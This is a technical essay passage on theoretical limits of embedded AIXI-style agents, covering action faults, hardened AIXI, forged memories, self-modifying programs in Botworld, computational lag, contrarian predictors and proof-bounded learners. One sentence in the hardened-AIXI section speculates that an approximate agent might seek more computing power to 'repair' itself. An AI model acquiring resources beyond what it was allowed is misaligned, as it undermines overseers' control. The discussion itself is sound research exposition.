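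Wyeth suggests changing the game so that overheating makes the agent carry out actions it didn't choose. This version is harder for AIXI because it plans its own actions instead of predicting them.

### Intended and executed actions

He illustrates it with an example by Samuel Alexander, in which a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site and radiation in some of the rooms can flip bits in its computer. Suppose that the robot can enter such a room or a safe one, which pays 5. In the radioactive room, it can do its work, which pays 10, or wreck the equipment, which pays −20. It always intends to work, but with probability 0.3 radiation flips the action to the other one. Entering is therefore worth

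```
0.7·10 + 0.3·(−20)  =  1
```

and the robot should choose the safe room. Whether it can learn this depends on what its history records.

Suppose the history records the actions the robot executes. After a flip, it contains "wreck, −20", which agrees with the true hypothesis that working pays 10 and wrecking pays −20. An agent that plans as AIXI does then assumes that it will choose the better action next time, so it values entering at 10 and goes back in. AIXI doesn't update on its own actions, so no number of flips counts as evidence against this plan. In ten visits the robot earns a total of 10 on average, when it could have earned 50 in the safe room.

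Now suppose the history records the actions that the robot intends. After a flip, the history contains "work, −20". To the agent, working in this room is a gamble that a short computable environment can describe. If the agent starts with weight 0.9 on "working always gives a reward of 10" and 0.1 on the true gamble, it values entering at 9.1 and goes in. The first −20, which comes after about three visits on average, rules out the optimistic hypothesis. The agent now values working at 1 and intending to wreck the equipment, in the hope of a flip, at −11, so it stays out.

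Self-reflective AIXI, which predicts its later actions instead of maximising over them, can learn to avoid the room even from a record of executed actions.

| Agent | Entry after a flip | Lesson | Value of entering | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans like AIXI, records executed actions | "wreck, −20" | Wrecking is bad | 10 | Enter |
| Plans like AIXI, records intended actions | "work, −20" | Working here is risky | 1 | Stay out |
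| Self-reflective AIXI, records executed actions | "wreck, −20" | "I wreck things here 30% of the time" | 1 | Stay out |

Wyeth gives conditions under which this works in general. The environment, the agent's policy and the corruption must be computable with the reflective oracle, and the corruption must leave every action with at least some fixed positive probability. The agent's estimate for each action then approaches the true value of taking that action and then behaving as the agent actually does, faults included. The random faults serve as exploration. In the islands example, a fault would eventually make the agent jump into the water and discover that it can swim.

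### Hardened AIXI

A robot may have no reliable record of its intentions, since the fault can occur anywhere between the decision and the motor. Wyeth and Hutter devised a variant that reconstructs them. He calls it hardened AIXI, after the radiation hardening of electronics. At every step the agent disregards its record of past actions and works out from its percepts what AIXI would have chosen:

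```
a*_1  =  AIXI(empty history)
a*_t  =  AIXI(a*_1 e_1 … a*_{t−1} e_{t−1})
```

It then plans as if these had been its actions. If AIXI would have chosen "work" and the reward was −20, the reconstructed history contains "work, −20", as in the second row of the table. If the robot can see its own arm, the history still contains information about the executed action, because the camera image is part of the percept.

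Let f be the rule by which faults change the agent's actions, and let μ_f be an environment that first applies f to each action and then responds as μ would. Then

```
value of hardened AIXI in μ, with faults f  =  value of ordinary AIXI in μ_f, without faults
```

The two values are equal because both agents choose the same actions after the same percepts, and those actions are then subject to the same faults. If μ and f are computable, μ_f is in AIXI's class, so the agent can learn about radiation as it learns about any other part of its environment, with the same guarantees and the same gaps.

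The variant also strengthens the case for teaching by near misses. Engineers can interfere harmlessly with the robot's circuits while it watches. If it learns that magnets, electrodes and heat change its actions according to physical laws, a simple extrapolation predicts that an anvil would corrupt them permanently. This argument is informal because it assumes that the robot gives such an extrapolation reasonable weight.

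Hardened AIXI copes with some faults that self-reflective AIXI doesn't. If a fault always swaps left and right, hardened AIXI learns to choose left in order to go right, while self-reflective AIXI keeps choosing right and going left. Wyeth considers self-reflective AIXI's behavior reasonable because a decision theory should identify the action an agent wants to carry out, assuming the agent has control.

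If an approximation of hardened AIXI gains computing power, it may calculate that it should have acted differently in the past, and so mistake its earlier errors for faults. It might then seek more computing power to "repair" itself. Whether this would happen is an open question.

### Memories that the environment can edit

Hardened AIXI assumes its record of percepts is accurate, but a real machine stores that record in the world too. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) studies what happens if the environment can rewrite that record. In the paper's model, each output of the environment replaces the agent's entire memory.

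The agent can detect a forged memory only by checking whether the actions in it are the ones its policy would have chosen, which is the same calculation hardened AIXI uses. If the actions differ, the memory is false, but a false memory can also pass this test. For example, an environment could repeatedly let the history grow for ten steps, delete the last five and change the last remaining observation. After 1,000 steps, it would have made 100 edits and left a memory of about 500 steps in which every action is consistent with the policy.

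A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps, but Orseau and Ring argue that it wouldn't protect an agent like AIXI from other forgeries. In some environments AIXI stops exploring and its behaviour becomes computable. The environment can then write a complete false history of the right length, containing exactly the actions AIXI would have taken. It could even alternate at every step between a past in which every observation was 0 and one in which every observation was 1. They think an agent that acts only to gain knowledge would be harder to deceive, because its actions stay unpredictable. They acknowledge that these arguments are not full proofs.

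They do prove that random behaviour can help. Consider an environment that gives the agent the same memory and a reward of 0 after each of its first two steps. The environment records the agent's second action. From the third step on, it gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes any other action, and otherwise gives 0 and restores the same memory. A deterministic agent always takes the same action when it has the same memory, so it repeats its second action and never gets a reward above 0. With two actions available, an agent that chooses by tossing a coin gets an average reward of 1/2 per step, so its lead in total reward grows without limit.

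If its memory were intact, a deterministic agent could notice that its second action never yields reward and switch to the other one. Randomness has no such advantage in AIXI's usual setting, where some deterministic policy is optimal for any given beliefs.

Orseau and Ring also try to define an agent that knows its memory may be false. Such an agent doesn't know how many steps have passed. To judge which environment could have produced its memory, it needs to know how it acted in the past, but that depends on what it remembered then. They avoid this regress by giving every possible sequence of past actions equal weight. Under this weighting, an environment that copies the agent's actions into its memory has only about a one in a million chance of producing a string of twenty 1s at step 20. That probability would be misleading for an agent that always chooses 1. They suspect that there is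 no single correct way to assign these probabilities.

### An agent that has to rewrite its program

How the environment treats an agent can also depend on the agent's program. Soares built a game like this in Botworld, a simulated grid in which each robot carries a computer made of registers. One robot, Rob, has cargo worth $1, and another, Omega, has cargo worth $100. Omega will trade if Rob commits first. It can't simulate Rob's whole program, so it checks that Rob's first eight registers contain a simple program that will drop the cargo.

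If AIXItl runs on Rob's computer and can write only to the output register, it never gets the $100, however large the prize is or however often it plays, because it can't change the other registers. A short program written for this game wins easily. Hutter described AIXItl as superior to any other agent with the same limits on time and length, but this game is a counterexample when the world can see the agent's program. Omega would reject any robot whose registers fail the check, not only AIXItl.

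Several commenters blamed the way AIXItl is connected to the robot. One noted that if the connection lacked the command "move right", no program could move right, however intelligent. Another pointed out that the short program wins because its author knew the rules, whereas a learner with access to its own code would probably break that code before learning anything.

Soares replied that if AIXItl's output could overwrite its program, the robot might stop being AIXItl after the first step, and the theorems about AIXItl would then no longer apply. One commenter's design avoids this by having AIXItl output a complete program. The machine backs up AIXItl, runs the new program until it ends and then restores the backup, so each program is a single action from AIXItl's point of view. But AIXItl doesn't control the backup or know that its survival depends on it.

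The failure in Botworld therefore differs from the one in the radioactive room. AIXItl could learn to predict which robots Omega trades with, but it lacks an action that would make it one of them. A designer can supply that action with better wiring, but has to know in advance which parts of the machine will matter.

### Which model of itself would the agent believe?

So far, the agent has believed that its choices have effects, even if faults sometimes alter them. Paul Christiano (2011), in *AIXI and Existential Despair*, argues that a physical approximation of AIXI might give up this belief. Suppose the agent runs inside an indestructible box, with one wire for input and one for output, in a universe with simple laws. It considers two models:

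- **Model 1:** The agent's choices set the signal on the output wire, and physics determines everything else.
- **Model 2:** Physics determines everything, including the signal on the output wire, and the agent's choices are ignored.

Both models predict the percepts perfectly, because the computer in the box is a physical object and physics correctly predicts what it sends. They differ only about what would happen if the agent chose something else. Model 1 also has to specify where in the universe the choices take effect. Christiano supposes this takes about 10,000 bits, which favors Model 2 by a factor of 2^10,000.

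Model 2 assigns every choice the same value, so it has no influence on which action the agent prefers. This would be harmless if Model 1 then determined the preference, but many models of intermediate length also affect it. One is identical to Model 2 except that a large reward follows if the agent ever outputs a particular 19-bit string. If the exception takes 100 bits, this model outweighs Model 1 by a factor of 2^9,900. The agent tries the string, gets no reward and moves on to the next one. There are over 500,000 strings of that length alone, and Christiano expects the agent's behaviour to become erratic.

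A commenter objected that for every model that rewards a string, an equally simple one punishes it, so the two should cancel. But with a factor of 2^9,900, the cancellation would have to be almost perfect. Another objection is that AIXI's hypotheses receive its actions as input, so the complexity of the actions doesn't add to the length of the hypotheses. This is true, but a program still needs instructions for where to apply the actions. It is unclear how long those instructions must be, because both models have to locate the input wire, and once a program has done that, it may need far fewer than 10,000 additional bits to find the output wire.

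Christiano also describes how an approximate agent might stop believing Model 2. It can't simulate the whole universe, which includes its own computer, so it can check Model 2's predictions for only some of its output. Suppose it checks one bit in ten and treats each of the others as a coin flip that Model 2 happened to get right. After 12,000 bits of output, the 10,800 unchecked bits add up to a penalty larger than Model 2's 10,000-bit advantage, and the agent goes back to believing Model 1.

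He doesn't expect this to last. A sensible reasoner would give some fixed probability to physics producing exactly the output it sees, even without checking every bit, and then the penalty would stop growing. The agent might also observe its own circuits at work, which would remove most of Model 1's advantage. If it did settle on Model 1, it would again regard its choices as independent of its hardware, which brings back the anvil problem.

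The informal case for hardened AIXI has a similar weakness. Hardened AIXI knows exactly what it chose, but a physical model of its circuits predicts those choices only roughly, so the evidence favours the hypothesis that its choices take effect. This advantage would shrink if the agent became fast enough to predict its own circuits.

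## What if the world computes faster than the agent can model it?

An agent that predicts its own circuits needs a model that runs faster than the circuits running it. The rest of the world poses a similar problem if it keeps changing while the agent computes. AIXI's formula assumes that the environment never changes until the agent has acted.

### A world that keeps moving

*Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this arrangement turn-based. The environment pauses while the agent selects an action, and the agent pauses until the next observation arrives. In real-time interaction, both sides step in unison, and each new pair of state s and action a comes from the old pair:

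```
turn-based:   a_t from s_t,  then  s_{t+1} from (s_t, a_t)
real-time:    s_{t+1} and a_{t+1} at the same time, both from (s_t, a_t)
```

A real-time agent's action is therefore always one step out of date. If a ball moves one unit per step and a robot reaches for it where it sees it, at position 10, the ball will be at 11 when the hand arrives.

Most current reasoning training for language models is also turn-based. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) points out that this works well for coding and most computer use, where nothing changes until the model acts, but not in environments that change while the model is reasoning.

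AIXI can handle a fixed delay, because an environment that stores each action and applies it one step later is still computable. It can also handle simultaneous moves in a game, because the environment's next percept need not depend on the agent's latest action. Problems arise when the delay depends on how much the agent computes.

Suppose the world makes one transition per tick, and the agent needs three ticks to simulate one transition. After 300 ticks the world is at step 300 but the agent's model has only reached step 100, so the forecast for step 100 arrives 200 ticks too late. This 200-step gap is the computational lag. After n ticks the lag is 2n/3 steps, so it keeps growing.

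Fresh observations help only partly. If the agent can see the whole state at tick 300, it can restart its model from that state, and the lag drops to zero. But forecasting ten ticks ahead takes 30 ticks, so the forecast for tick 310 is ready at tick 330. If part of the state is hidden, the agent may have to compute that part from an earlier state, and then the lag keeps growing.

### Laws with shortcuts

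This calculation assumes that the agent simulates the world one step at a time, but in some worlds it can skip steps. Suppose the state is a number that starts at 1, and at every tick the world multiplies it by 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 1,000,003. The state at tick one million is the remainder of 3^1,000,000, which the agent can compute by repeated squaring (3², 3⁴, 3⁸ and so on) in at most 40 multiplications. Even if each multiplication takes 1,000 ticks, the agent has the answer by tick 40,000, which is 960,000 ticks before the world reaches that state.

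An agent can be much slower than its world and still predict it. It can also be much smaller, as when a desktop computer predicts eclipses in the solar system. Prediction depends on whether a faster model exists for the things the agent needs to know, and whether the agent can find it.

The model that is easiest to learn may be too slow to use. The rules of a chess endgame are short, so an agent can learn them from a few games, but working out the best move from them may take hours. A table of the best move in every position gives the answer at once, but it is so long that an agent would have to observe an enormous number of games to learn it. An agent that has learned only the rules may run out of time and lose, even though its hypothesis is correct.

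If the agent has idle time between games, it can use the rules to compute the table, or to check that some quick program gives the same moves as the slow search. It then combines the learning speed of the short hypothesis with the playing speed of the long one. This works only if the idle time comes before the answers are due and a quick equivalent exists.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) discusses the example of RSA encryption, which uses a public number that is the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can decrypt the messages. The rule "factor the number, then decrypt" is short, so AIXI needs very little information to learn it, but factoring takes extremely long and nobody knows of a quick equivalent. Hutter considers the separation between the amount of data an agent needs and the amount of computation one of the key insights of his theory. That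 separation is harmless only if the environment doesn't change while the agent computes. AIXItl could in principle factor one public number before its first action and decrypt easily from then on, although no practical amount of preparation would be enough. If every message came with a new key, the preparation would be useless.

### The cost of a time limit

There are two ways to put limits on AIXI. The more direct one keeps only the environments whose programs are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per cycle:

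```
ξ_{t,l}(x)  =  Σ 2^(−ℓ(ρ)) · ρ(x)      over all ρ with length ≤ l and time ≤ t
```

The agent evaluates this mixture by running about 2^l programs for up to t steps each. With l = 20 and t = 1,000, that is about a billion steps per cycle, while each world it considers takes at most a thousand. Planning multiplies this by the number of possible futures. With two possible actions, two possible percepts and a horizon of five cycles, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 futures, so the total is about a trillion steps.

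Hutter considers this version useless in practice because it plans by brute force, and a brute-force chess program limited to a reasonable time plays very badly. AIXItl runs policies instead of environments. In each cycle, it gives every admitted policy of up to l bits t steps to output an action and an estimate of that action's value, then chooses the action with the highest estimate. This also takes on the order of 2^l·t steps per cycle. Before the first cycle, AIXItl must also search for the proofs used to admit policies, which takes about P²·2^P steps for proofs of P bits. Even for very short proofs of 100 bits, that is about 10^34 steps.

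In a turn-based world, this much computation doesn't weaken any guarantee. Now suppose the world runs at the agent's speed and keeps running while the agent computes. A world that needs 1,000 steps to produce a percept then produces about a million percepts while the agent chooses one action. If we treat that whole interval as one cycle, the world does about a billion steps of work per cycle, so the limit of 1,000 steps excludes it unless a shortcut can produce the same result within the limit.

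Raising the limit t doesn't help. If t is a billion, the agent's cycle grows to about 10^15 steps, and the world also does about 10^15 steps in that time. A cycle takes about 2^l·t steps, which is always more than t, so the agent never catches up. This is an inference from Hutter's formula for computation time, not one of his theorems, and it applies to his construction, not to every possible agent. Running the million programs in parallel would shorten the cycle to about 1,000 ticks, but a world built from the same kind of hardware can also do many steps per tick.

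A more efficient design might need less computation, though Hutter thinks that removing the factor 2^l without giving up universality will almost certainly be very difficult. Even if someone does, a simple argument shows that the agent needs at least as much computation time as the worlds it learns.

### The contrarian world

Putnam's argument used a contrarian world, a program that runs a predictor and then prints a bit to which the predictor assigns a low probability. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) works out how complex this program has to be. If the predictor outputs a single bit each time, the contrarian prints the opposite, so the predictor is always wrong. The shortest program for the contrarian's sequence is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest program for the predictor. Adding coin flips to the predictor doesn't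 help much, because the contrarian can estimate the predictor's probabilities to any desired accuracy.

The contrarian also needs little extra time, because after running the predictor it only has to flip one bit.

Let the predictor be the time-limited mixture with l = 10,000 and t = 1,000,000. Its program consists of a loop that runs other programs, plus these two numbers. If the loop takes 2,000 bits, the contrarian takes perhaps 2,100, well within the length limit. But the contrarian can't be one of the mixture's hypotheses. If it were, its weight would be at least 2^(−2,100), and the mixture's total loss on its sequence could never exceed 2,100·ln 2, or about 1,456. The mixture loses at least ln 2 on every bit, so its total loss grows without bound.

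So the contrarian must exceed the time limit. Since it needs only a few steps more than the mixture, the mixture itself must take about a million steps or more on at least some bits. This is a theorem, and the last two paragraphs are its proof. (With l = 20 there would be no room for the loop, so the length limit would exclude the contrarian too.)

A second predictor with a high enough time limit includes this contrarian among its hypotheses. If it always guesses the bit it considers more likely, each wrong guess adds at least ln 2 to its log loss, so it makes at most 2,100 wrong guesses ever. The second predictor has its own, even slower contrarian, and so on without end. With enough extra computation, a predictor can learn a given contrarian, or a contrarian can defeat a given predictor.

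The contrarian needs a few more steps per bit than the predictor, whereas the mixture takes about 2^l times as many steps as the worlds it learns. The theorem requires only that the predictor take roughly as long as those worlds, so the computation time known to be sufficient is far greater than the time known to be necessary.

All of this assumes the contrarian produces its bit without seeing the forecast. A world that receives the forecast first can invert it in one step, and an agent whose forecasts count as actions can learn that the world does this.

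The argument also applies to other computable versions of AIXI. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2019) presents a family of agents that drops AIXItl's limit on program length. These agents are still computable, so each has a contrarian.

### How complex a general predictor must be

Legg (2008) says in *Machine Super Intelligence* that the practical methods derived from AIXI have all fallen far short of the theory. He asks whether people just haven't found the right way to turn the theory into a practical method, or whether something more fundamental prevents it. Part of his answer concerns the length of programs and allows them unlimited time to run.

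A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. For any computable sequence, a predictor that outputs that sequence's bits whatever it observes will learn it. A very simple predictor can also learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 learns a sequence of a million random bits followed by zeros. But Legg and colleagues prove that a predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of at least n, up to a constant. Such a predictor fails on its contrarian's sequence, in which each bit is the opposite of what the predictor predicts, so that sequence must need a program of more than n bits. The predictor is at least as complex as this sequence, again up to a constant.

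Predictors that come close to this minimum exist. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg's earlier paper, builds one from h, the number of programs of up to n bits that never stop printing. After seeing k bits, the predictor runs all the programs in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits, then predicts the next bit with one whose output matches the bits seen so far. Eventually these h programs are exactly the ones that never stop printing, and from then on each mistake eliminates a wrong program. Writing down h takes about n bits, so almost all of the predictor's complexity is information about which programs stop.

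The time-limited mixture lacks this information and uses a cut-off at t steps instead. The cut-off keeps its program short, which is why it can't be a general predictor. Raising l from 10,000 to a billion adds only a few dozen bits to its description, so it is still always wrong on some sequence whose program is about 2,100 bits long.

The theorem also holds for complexity measures that count computation time per bit, because flipping a bit adds little complexity under any reasonable measure. A predictor that learns everything up to some combined level of length and time must itself have about that level of complexity.

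In any consistent formal system rich enough to state the question, once n passes a critical level, nobody can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Otherwise a short program could search through all proofs until it found one for such a predictor, and print the predictor. The program would need only about log n bits to specify n, but the predictor would have a complexity of about n, which is impossible when n is large. Legg and colleagues put the critical level at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine.

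These results apply to predictors that must succeed on every sequence up to a certain complexity, and the proofs use a sequence designed to make the predictor fail. They don't show how well a simple predictor does on the sequences it is likely to meet.

### A computer that simulates its own universe

The world an embedded agent models includes the computer it runs on. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a fully detailed model of that world would have to contain a model of the agent as big as the whole agent, and that the agent has no room for a model that large.

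In one sense, a computer can nevertheless simulate the whole universe that contains it. *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024, revised January 2026) proves this for any universe that evolves computably and contains a computer that can run any program, with memory that can grow as needed. Wolpert leaves open whether our universe meets these conditions.

Wolpert divides the universe into a computer and everything else. He shows that for any future time Δt, there is a program that eventually halts and outputs the complete state of the universe at Δt, including the computer's own state. The program works for every initial state of everything else. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees programs that can in effect use their own code as data, which avoids an infinite regress of the computer simulating a computer that simulates a computer.

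But the answer always comes late. Suppose the simulation finished at Δt or earlier. The computer keeps its output once it has halted, so at Δt its memory n would consist of an encoding of the complete state at that moment, which includes both the state w of everything else and the memory itself:

```
n  =  ⟨w, n⟩
```

If w takes at least one bit to describe, the right side is longer than the left, which is impossible. The simulation of time Δt therefore always finishes after Δt. No shortcut or faster processor can remove this lag from a complete self-simulation, so it is provably unavoidable.

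Some programs satisfy the definition in ways that Wolpert calls cheating. The computer could wait until Δt and then copy what it observes. He rules this out by requiring that the computer receive nothing from its surroundings after an early step. An isolated computer can still record its own state at some moment, compute what the rest of the universe was like at that moment, record its state again when it has finished, and so on. Suppose each simulated step takes three ticks, as before, and ignore the time for copying:

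| Tick at which a round finishes | Moment it describes | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 13 | 4 | 9 |
| 40 | 13 | 27 |
| 121 | 40 | 81 |

The computer reproduces real states of its universe in the right order, but each is out of date by about two thirds of the elapsed time. It also covers only some moments, going straight from moment 13 to moment 40.

The theorem applies only to complete states of the universe. It doesn't rule out a computer forecasting the part of the universe relevant to it, such as tomorrow's tides, well in advance.

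### Questions that a device can't answer

Some forecasts are impossible for a device to get right, however fast it is. Suppose a device is asked at noon whether a lamp will be lit at one o'clock, and the lamp is wired to light at one if and only if the device answered "no". Either answer will be wrong, because the lamp stays dark after a "yes" and lights after a "no".

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, generalises this to inference devices. A device has a setup, which includes the question, and a yes-or-no answer, and both depend on the history of the universe. It infers a variable if, for each value the variable can take, there is a setup that guarantees the answer "yes" exactly when the variable has that value. No device can infer the opposite of its own answer. The same definition covers devices that observe, remember or control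 things. The result doesn't depend on the laws of physics, and it would hold even in a finite universe without chaos and for devices more powerful than any Turing machine.

A second device may well be able to predict the lamp, since the lamp isn't wired to that device's answers. But *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) defines strong inference devices, which are analogous to universal Turing machines, and proves that no universe can contain more than one of them.

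The lamp always does the opposite of the device's answer, and it needs no computing power to do so because the wire carries the answer to it. These theorems are therefore about how the device is connected to the world, not about lag, which is a matter of speed. They require an answer that is right in every possible history. A forecaster that can output "one half" avoids the contradiction, as the reflective oracle did, but its forecast doesn't show whether the lamp will be lit.

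### When the world runs the agent

*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) gives a formal model of a world that runs its agent. The paper is about continual learning, where an agent never finishes learning, and the "big world hypothesis" that the world is always bigger than the agent. Earlier work enforced this hypothesis by setting explicit limits on the agent. In this model, the agent is an automaton that the environment's dynamics simulate, so the environment necessarily has greater capacity than any agent inside it. AIXI and its environment, by contrast, are both unbounded.

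By the general rule about extra computation, such a world can always defeat the agent, and it needs less extra computation to do so than a separate world would. A separate contrarian has to run a second copy of the agent, but a world that already runs the agent needs only something like the lamp's wire, from the memory cell that holds the forecast to whatever the agent is forecasting. No theorem guarantees that the world will contain such a wire. The atoms of a warehouse do far more than the computer in its office can simulate, yet the computer can forecast the warehouse's temperature, because the temperature follows a simple law and doesn't depend on the forecast. A given agent should therefore be compared with the process that produces its percepts and rewards, not with the world's total capacity.

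If that process is too complex to simulate, the any-sequence bound still applies to the time-limited mixture. Suppose that a 20-bit program within the time limit gives the day's actual weather (rain or no rain) a probability of 0.8 every day. Its loss is 0.22 per day. With l = 20 and t = 1,000, the mixture loses at most 20·ln 2, or 13.9, more than this program in total, so after 1,000 days its average loss is at most 0.24, even though neither of them could simulate the atmosphere. An ordinary computer finishes the billion steps for each forecast long before the next morning, but it would be far too slow if the agent had to forecast the next microsecond.

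An embedded agent can also use the world around it to compute. Wyeth points out that AIXI would never need a calculator or a scratchpad, which is one reason he no longer believes that AIXI's theory can directly address agents with limited computation. An engineer who can't calculate the airflow around a wing in time can put a model of the wing in a wind tunnel and measure the airflow as it happens. This can shorten the lag for parts of the world that the agent can copy, but it doesn't help with the lamp.

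### Which side grows first

Wyeth warns that asking what an ideal embedded agent would do as computing power grows without limit may not avoid these details, because the limit may depend on how the agent's power grows relative to its environment's. He also sees a risk of ending up with a "theory of nothing", because every agent in a computationally bounded universe is itself bounded.

The contrarian is a concrete case, though what follows is an inference from the results above, not a theorem of Wyeth's. The agent guesses bits with a budget of *a* steps per bit, in a world with a budget of *b* steps per bit.

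| How the budgets grow | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| The agent always gets enough to run every program of up to l bits for b steps | At most l, if the world's program has up to l bits |
| The world always gets a few steps more than the agent | All of them, if the world is the agent's contrarian |

Both budgets go to infinity in both rows, but the share of wrong guesses goes to 0 in the first and stays at 1 in the second. So "an agent with unlimited computation" is not well defined until we also specify the world's computation. AIXI is an extreme case of the first row, since it has unlimited computation while every world it considers is the output of an ordinary program. Reflective oracles put the agent and the world at the same level of computational power. If the world runs the agent, the agent can't get ahead of the whole world as in the first row, because every step added to its budget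 adds at least one step to the world's, but it can get ahead of some parts of the world.

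## Does a shared clock make every computable world learnable?

A contrarian world beats a predictor by computing a little longer than the predictor does on each bit. The predictor can't detect this because its record contains the bits but not how long each one took. *Making Solomonoff Induction Effective or You Can Learn What You Can Bound* (Zimmermann and Cremers, 2012) traces the incomputability of Solomonoff induction to this missing timing information. The paper presents a computable learner that succeeds in many worlds without the timing information, and argues that with a clock it can learn every computable sequence.

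### Slow or stuck

Suppose a predictor is testing a program that printed the first 40 bits correctly but has since run for a billion steps without printing the next one. No computable procedure can always tell whether such a program will ever print another bit, so the predictor risks losing the true hypothesis if it drops the program and never issuing another forecast if it waits.

One could use only programs that never get stuck, but no program can list all of them. Sterkenburg gives the standard argument for functions on the whole numbers. Suppose a program could list every computable function that has a value for every input, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Then g(i) = f_i(i) + 1 would also be such a function, but it differs from each f_i at input i, so it isn't on the list. Any computable list of such functions is therefore incomplete, and a predictor that relies on one leaves out some possible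 worlds.

### Letting proofs set the time limit

Zimmermann and Cremers use proofs to decide how long to wait. They start with an axiom system Σ, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and a procedure that lists its theorems one by one. Some of these theorems state that a certain function always halts, meaning that the program for it stops on every input. After n observed bits, the learner computes a time limit from the first n theorems:

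```
g(n)  =  the largest f(n) among the functions f that the first n theorems prove always halt
```

If these theorems cover n² and 2^n, for example, the limit after ten bits is 1,024 steps. Σ must be sound, so that the functions really do halt and the learner can always finish computing the limit.

When the n-th bit arrives, the learner does the following:

1. It derives the n-th theorem and computes g(n).
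2. It runs every program of up to n bits, except those it has discarded, until the program has printed n bits or used g(n) steps.
3. If a program prints a wrong bit, the learner discards it for good.
4. If a program runs out of time, the learner suspends it. Its weight is zero for now, but it gets another try after the next bit.
5. If a program prints the observed bits in time, it is a candidate. Its weight is 2^(−(ℓ + k)), where ℓ is its length and k is the number of times it has returned from suspension.
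6. The learner rescales the candidates' weights to add up to 1 and uses the candidates to forecast the next bit. A candidate that exceeds the time limit for that bit counts as forecasting 0. If there are no candidates, the forecast is 1/2.

For example, suppose the limit is n², the world prints only 1s, and three programs of equal length are already under consideration. The first alternates between 1 and 0. The second prints a single 1 and then prints nothing more. The third prints only 1s but starts slowly, taking 1 step to print one bit, 6 to print two, 8 to print three and 10 to print four.

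| Bits seen | Time limit | Alternates | Gets stuck | Starts slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Candidate | Candidate | Candidate |
| 2 | 4 | Discarded | Suspended | Suspended |
| 3 | 9 | Discarded | Suspended | Candidate, weight halved |
| 4 | 16 | Discarded | Suspended | Candidate |

After the first bit, the alternating program forecasts 0, and so do the other two by default because they run out of time. The learner therefore assigns probability 1 to a 0, but the second bit is 1. Under log loss, the loss from this one mistake is infinite. After the second bit, there are no candidates and the forecast is 1/2. After the third, the slow starter is the only candidate, and its forecasts are correct from then on.

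### The generator-predictor theorem

The generator time of a program is the number of steps it needs to print its first n bits. The main theorem is that the learner learns a sequence if at least one program for it has a generator time that eventually stays at or below a function that Σ proves always halts. Learning means that for any ε > 0, after enough bits, the learner gives the correct continuation a probability above 1 − ε, however long the continuation is.

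To prove this, let p be such a program and f the function that bounds its generator time. From some step on, the theorem about f has been listed, so the time limit is at least f(n) and p finishes in time. The learner then never suspends p again, and p's weight stays at a fixed positive value.

After rescaling, the share of the weight held by programs that forecast correctly approaches 1. All starting weights add up to at most 1, so for any ε > 0 there is a length K such that the programs longer than K have a total weight below ε. Only finitely many programs have length K or less, and the learner eventually discards or permanently suspends every one of these that prints a wrong bit or gets stuck. A program that keeps returning from suspension loses half its weight each time.

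Halving a program's weight limits the harm from programs that print the right sequence but occasionally exceed the limit. Each time, such a program counts as forecasting 0, which may be wrong, and it rejoins once the limit has grown. If its weight stayed fixed, its wrong forecasts could mislead the learner forever. Halving keeps the total weight behind them to at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 times its starting weight. This is also why the learner can become confident about the whole future, not just the next bit.

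The theorem requires Σ to prove that f always halts, but not that f bounds the program's generator time, or even that the program keeps printing.

### Stronger axioms for slower worlds

Which sequences the learner can learn depends on which functions Σ can prove to halt. Zimmermann and Cremers compare axiom systems from reverse mathematics, the study of which axioms a theorem needs. RCA₀, the weakest of the field's five standard systems, can prove halting on every input for exactly the primitive recursive functions. A program can compute these using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before each loop begins. They include n², 2^n and towers of n exponents.

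The Ackermann function always halts, but it eventually grows faster than any primitive recursive function. In its usual form, with both inputs equal, its first four values are 1, 3, 7 and 61. The fifth is a tower of seven 2s (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on), minus 3. Suppose a sequence's generator time grows this fast, and no program for the sequence has a primitive recursive bound. Then RCA₀ can't provide a bound, and neither can the second system, which doesn't prove that any more functions halt. The third system, ACA₀, proves that the Ackermann function always halts, so its learner learns the sequence. But ACA₀ can't prove that the Goodstein function, which grows even faster, always halts. Other functions always halt, but none of the five systems can prove that they do.

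Zimmermann and Cremers conclude that the RCA₀ learner can't learn the Ackermann sequence. Their theorem doesn't imply this, because it only gives a condition under which the learner succeeds. The time limit g eventually exceeds every function that Σ proves to halt, so a program can stay within it without having a provable bound, and the learner then learns its sequence anyway. (The published proof overlooks such programs, but they do no harm because they print the right bits.)

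A slightly different claim does hold. Once the learner has learned a sequence, a program can generate the sequence by storing the bits so far, running the learner on them, and printing whichever next bit the learner gives the higher probability. So the learner can't learn a sequence if every program that generates it is slower than this one would be. The RCA₀ learner therefore fails on an Ackermann-like sequence if the time needed to generate it grows fast enough. The difference between the systems is only theoretical, because even the fifth bit of such a sequence would take too long to compute.

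No axiom system is strong enough for every computable sequence. Σ can't even prove that its own time limit g always halts. If it could, it could also prove that g + 1 always halts, and g would eventually have to be at least as large as g + 1, which is impossible.

The contrarian is consistent with the theorem for the same reason. The learner never learns the contrarian's sequence, so no function that Σ proves to halt can bound the contrarian's generator time. If we add to Σ the axiom that the learner always produces its next forecast, the stronger system can prove such a bound, and its learner learns the old contrarian's sequence. But the new learner can't learn the sequence of the contrarian built against it.

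### Recording the ticks

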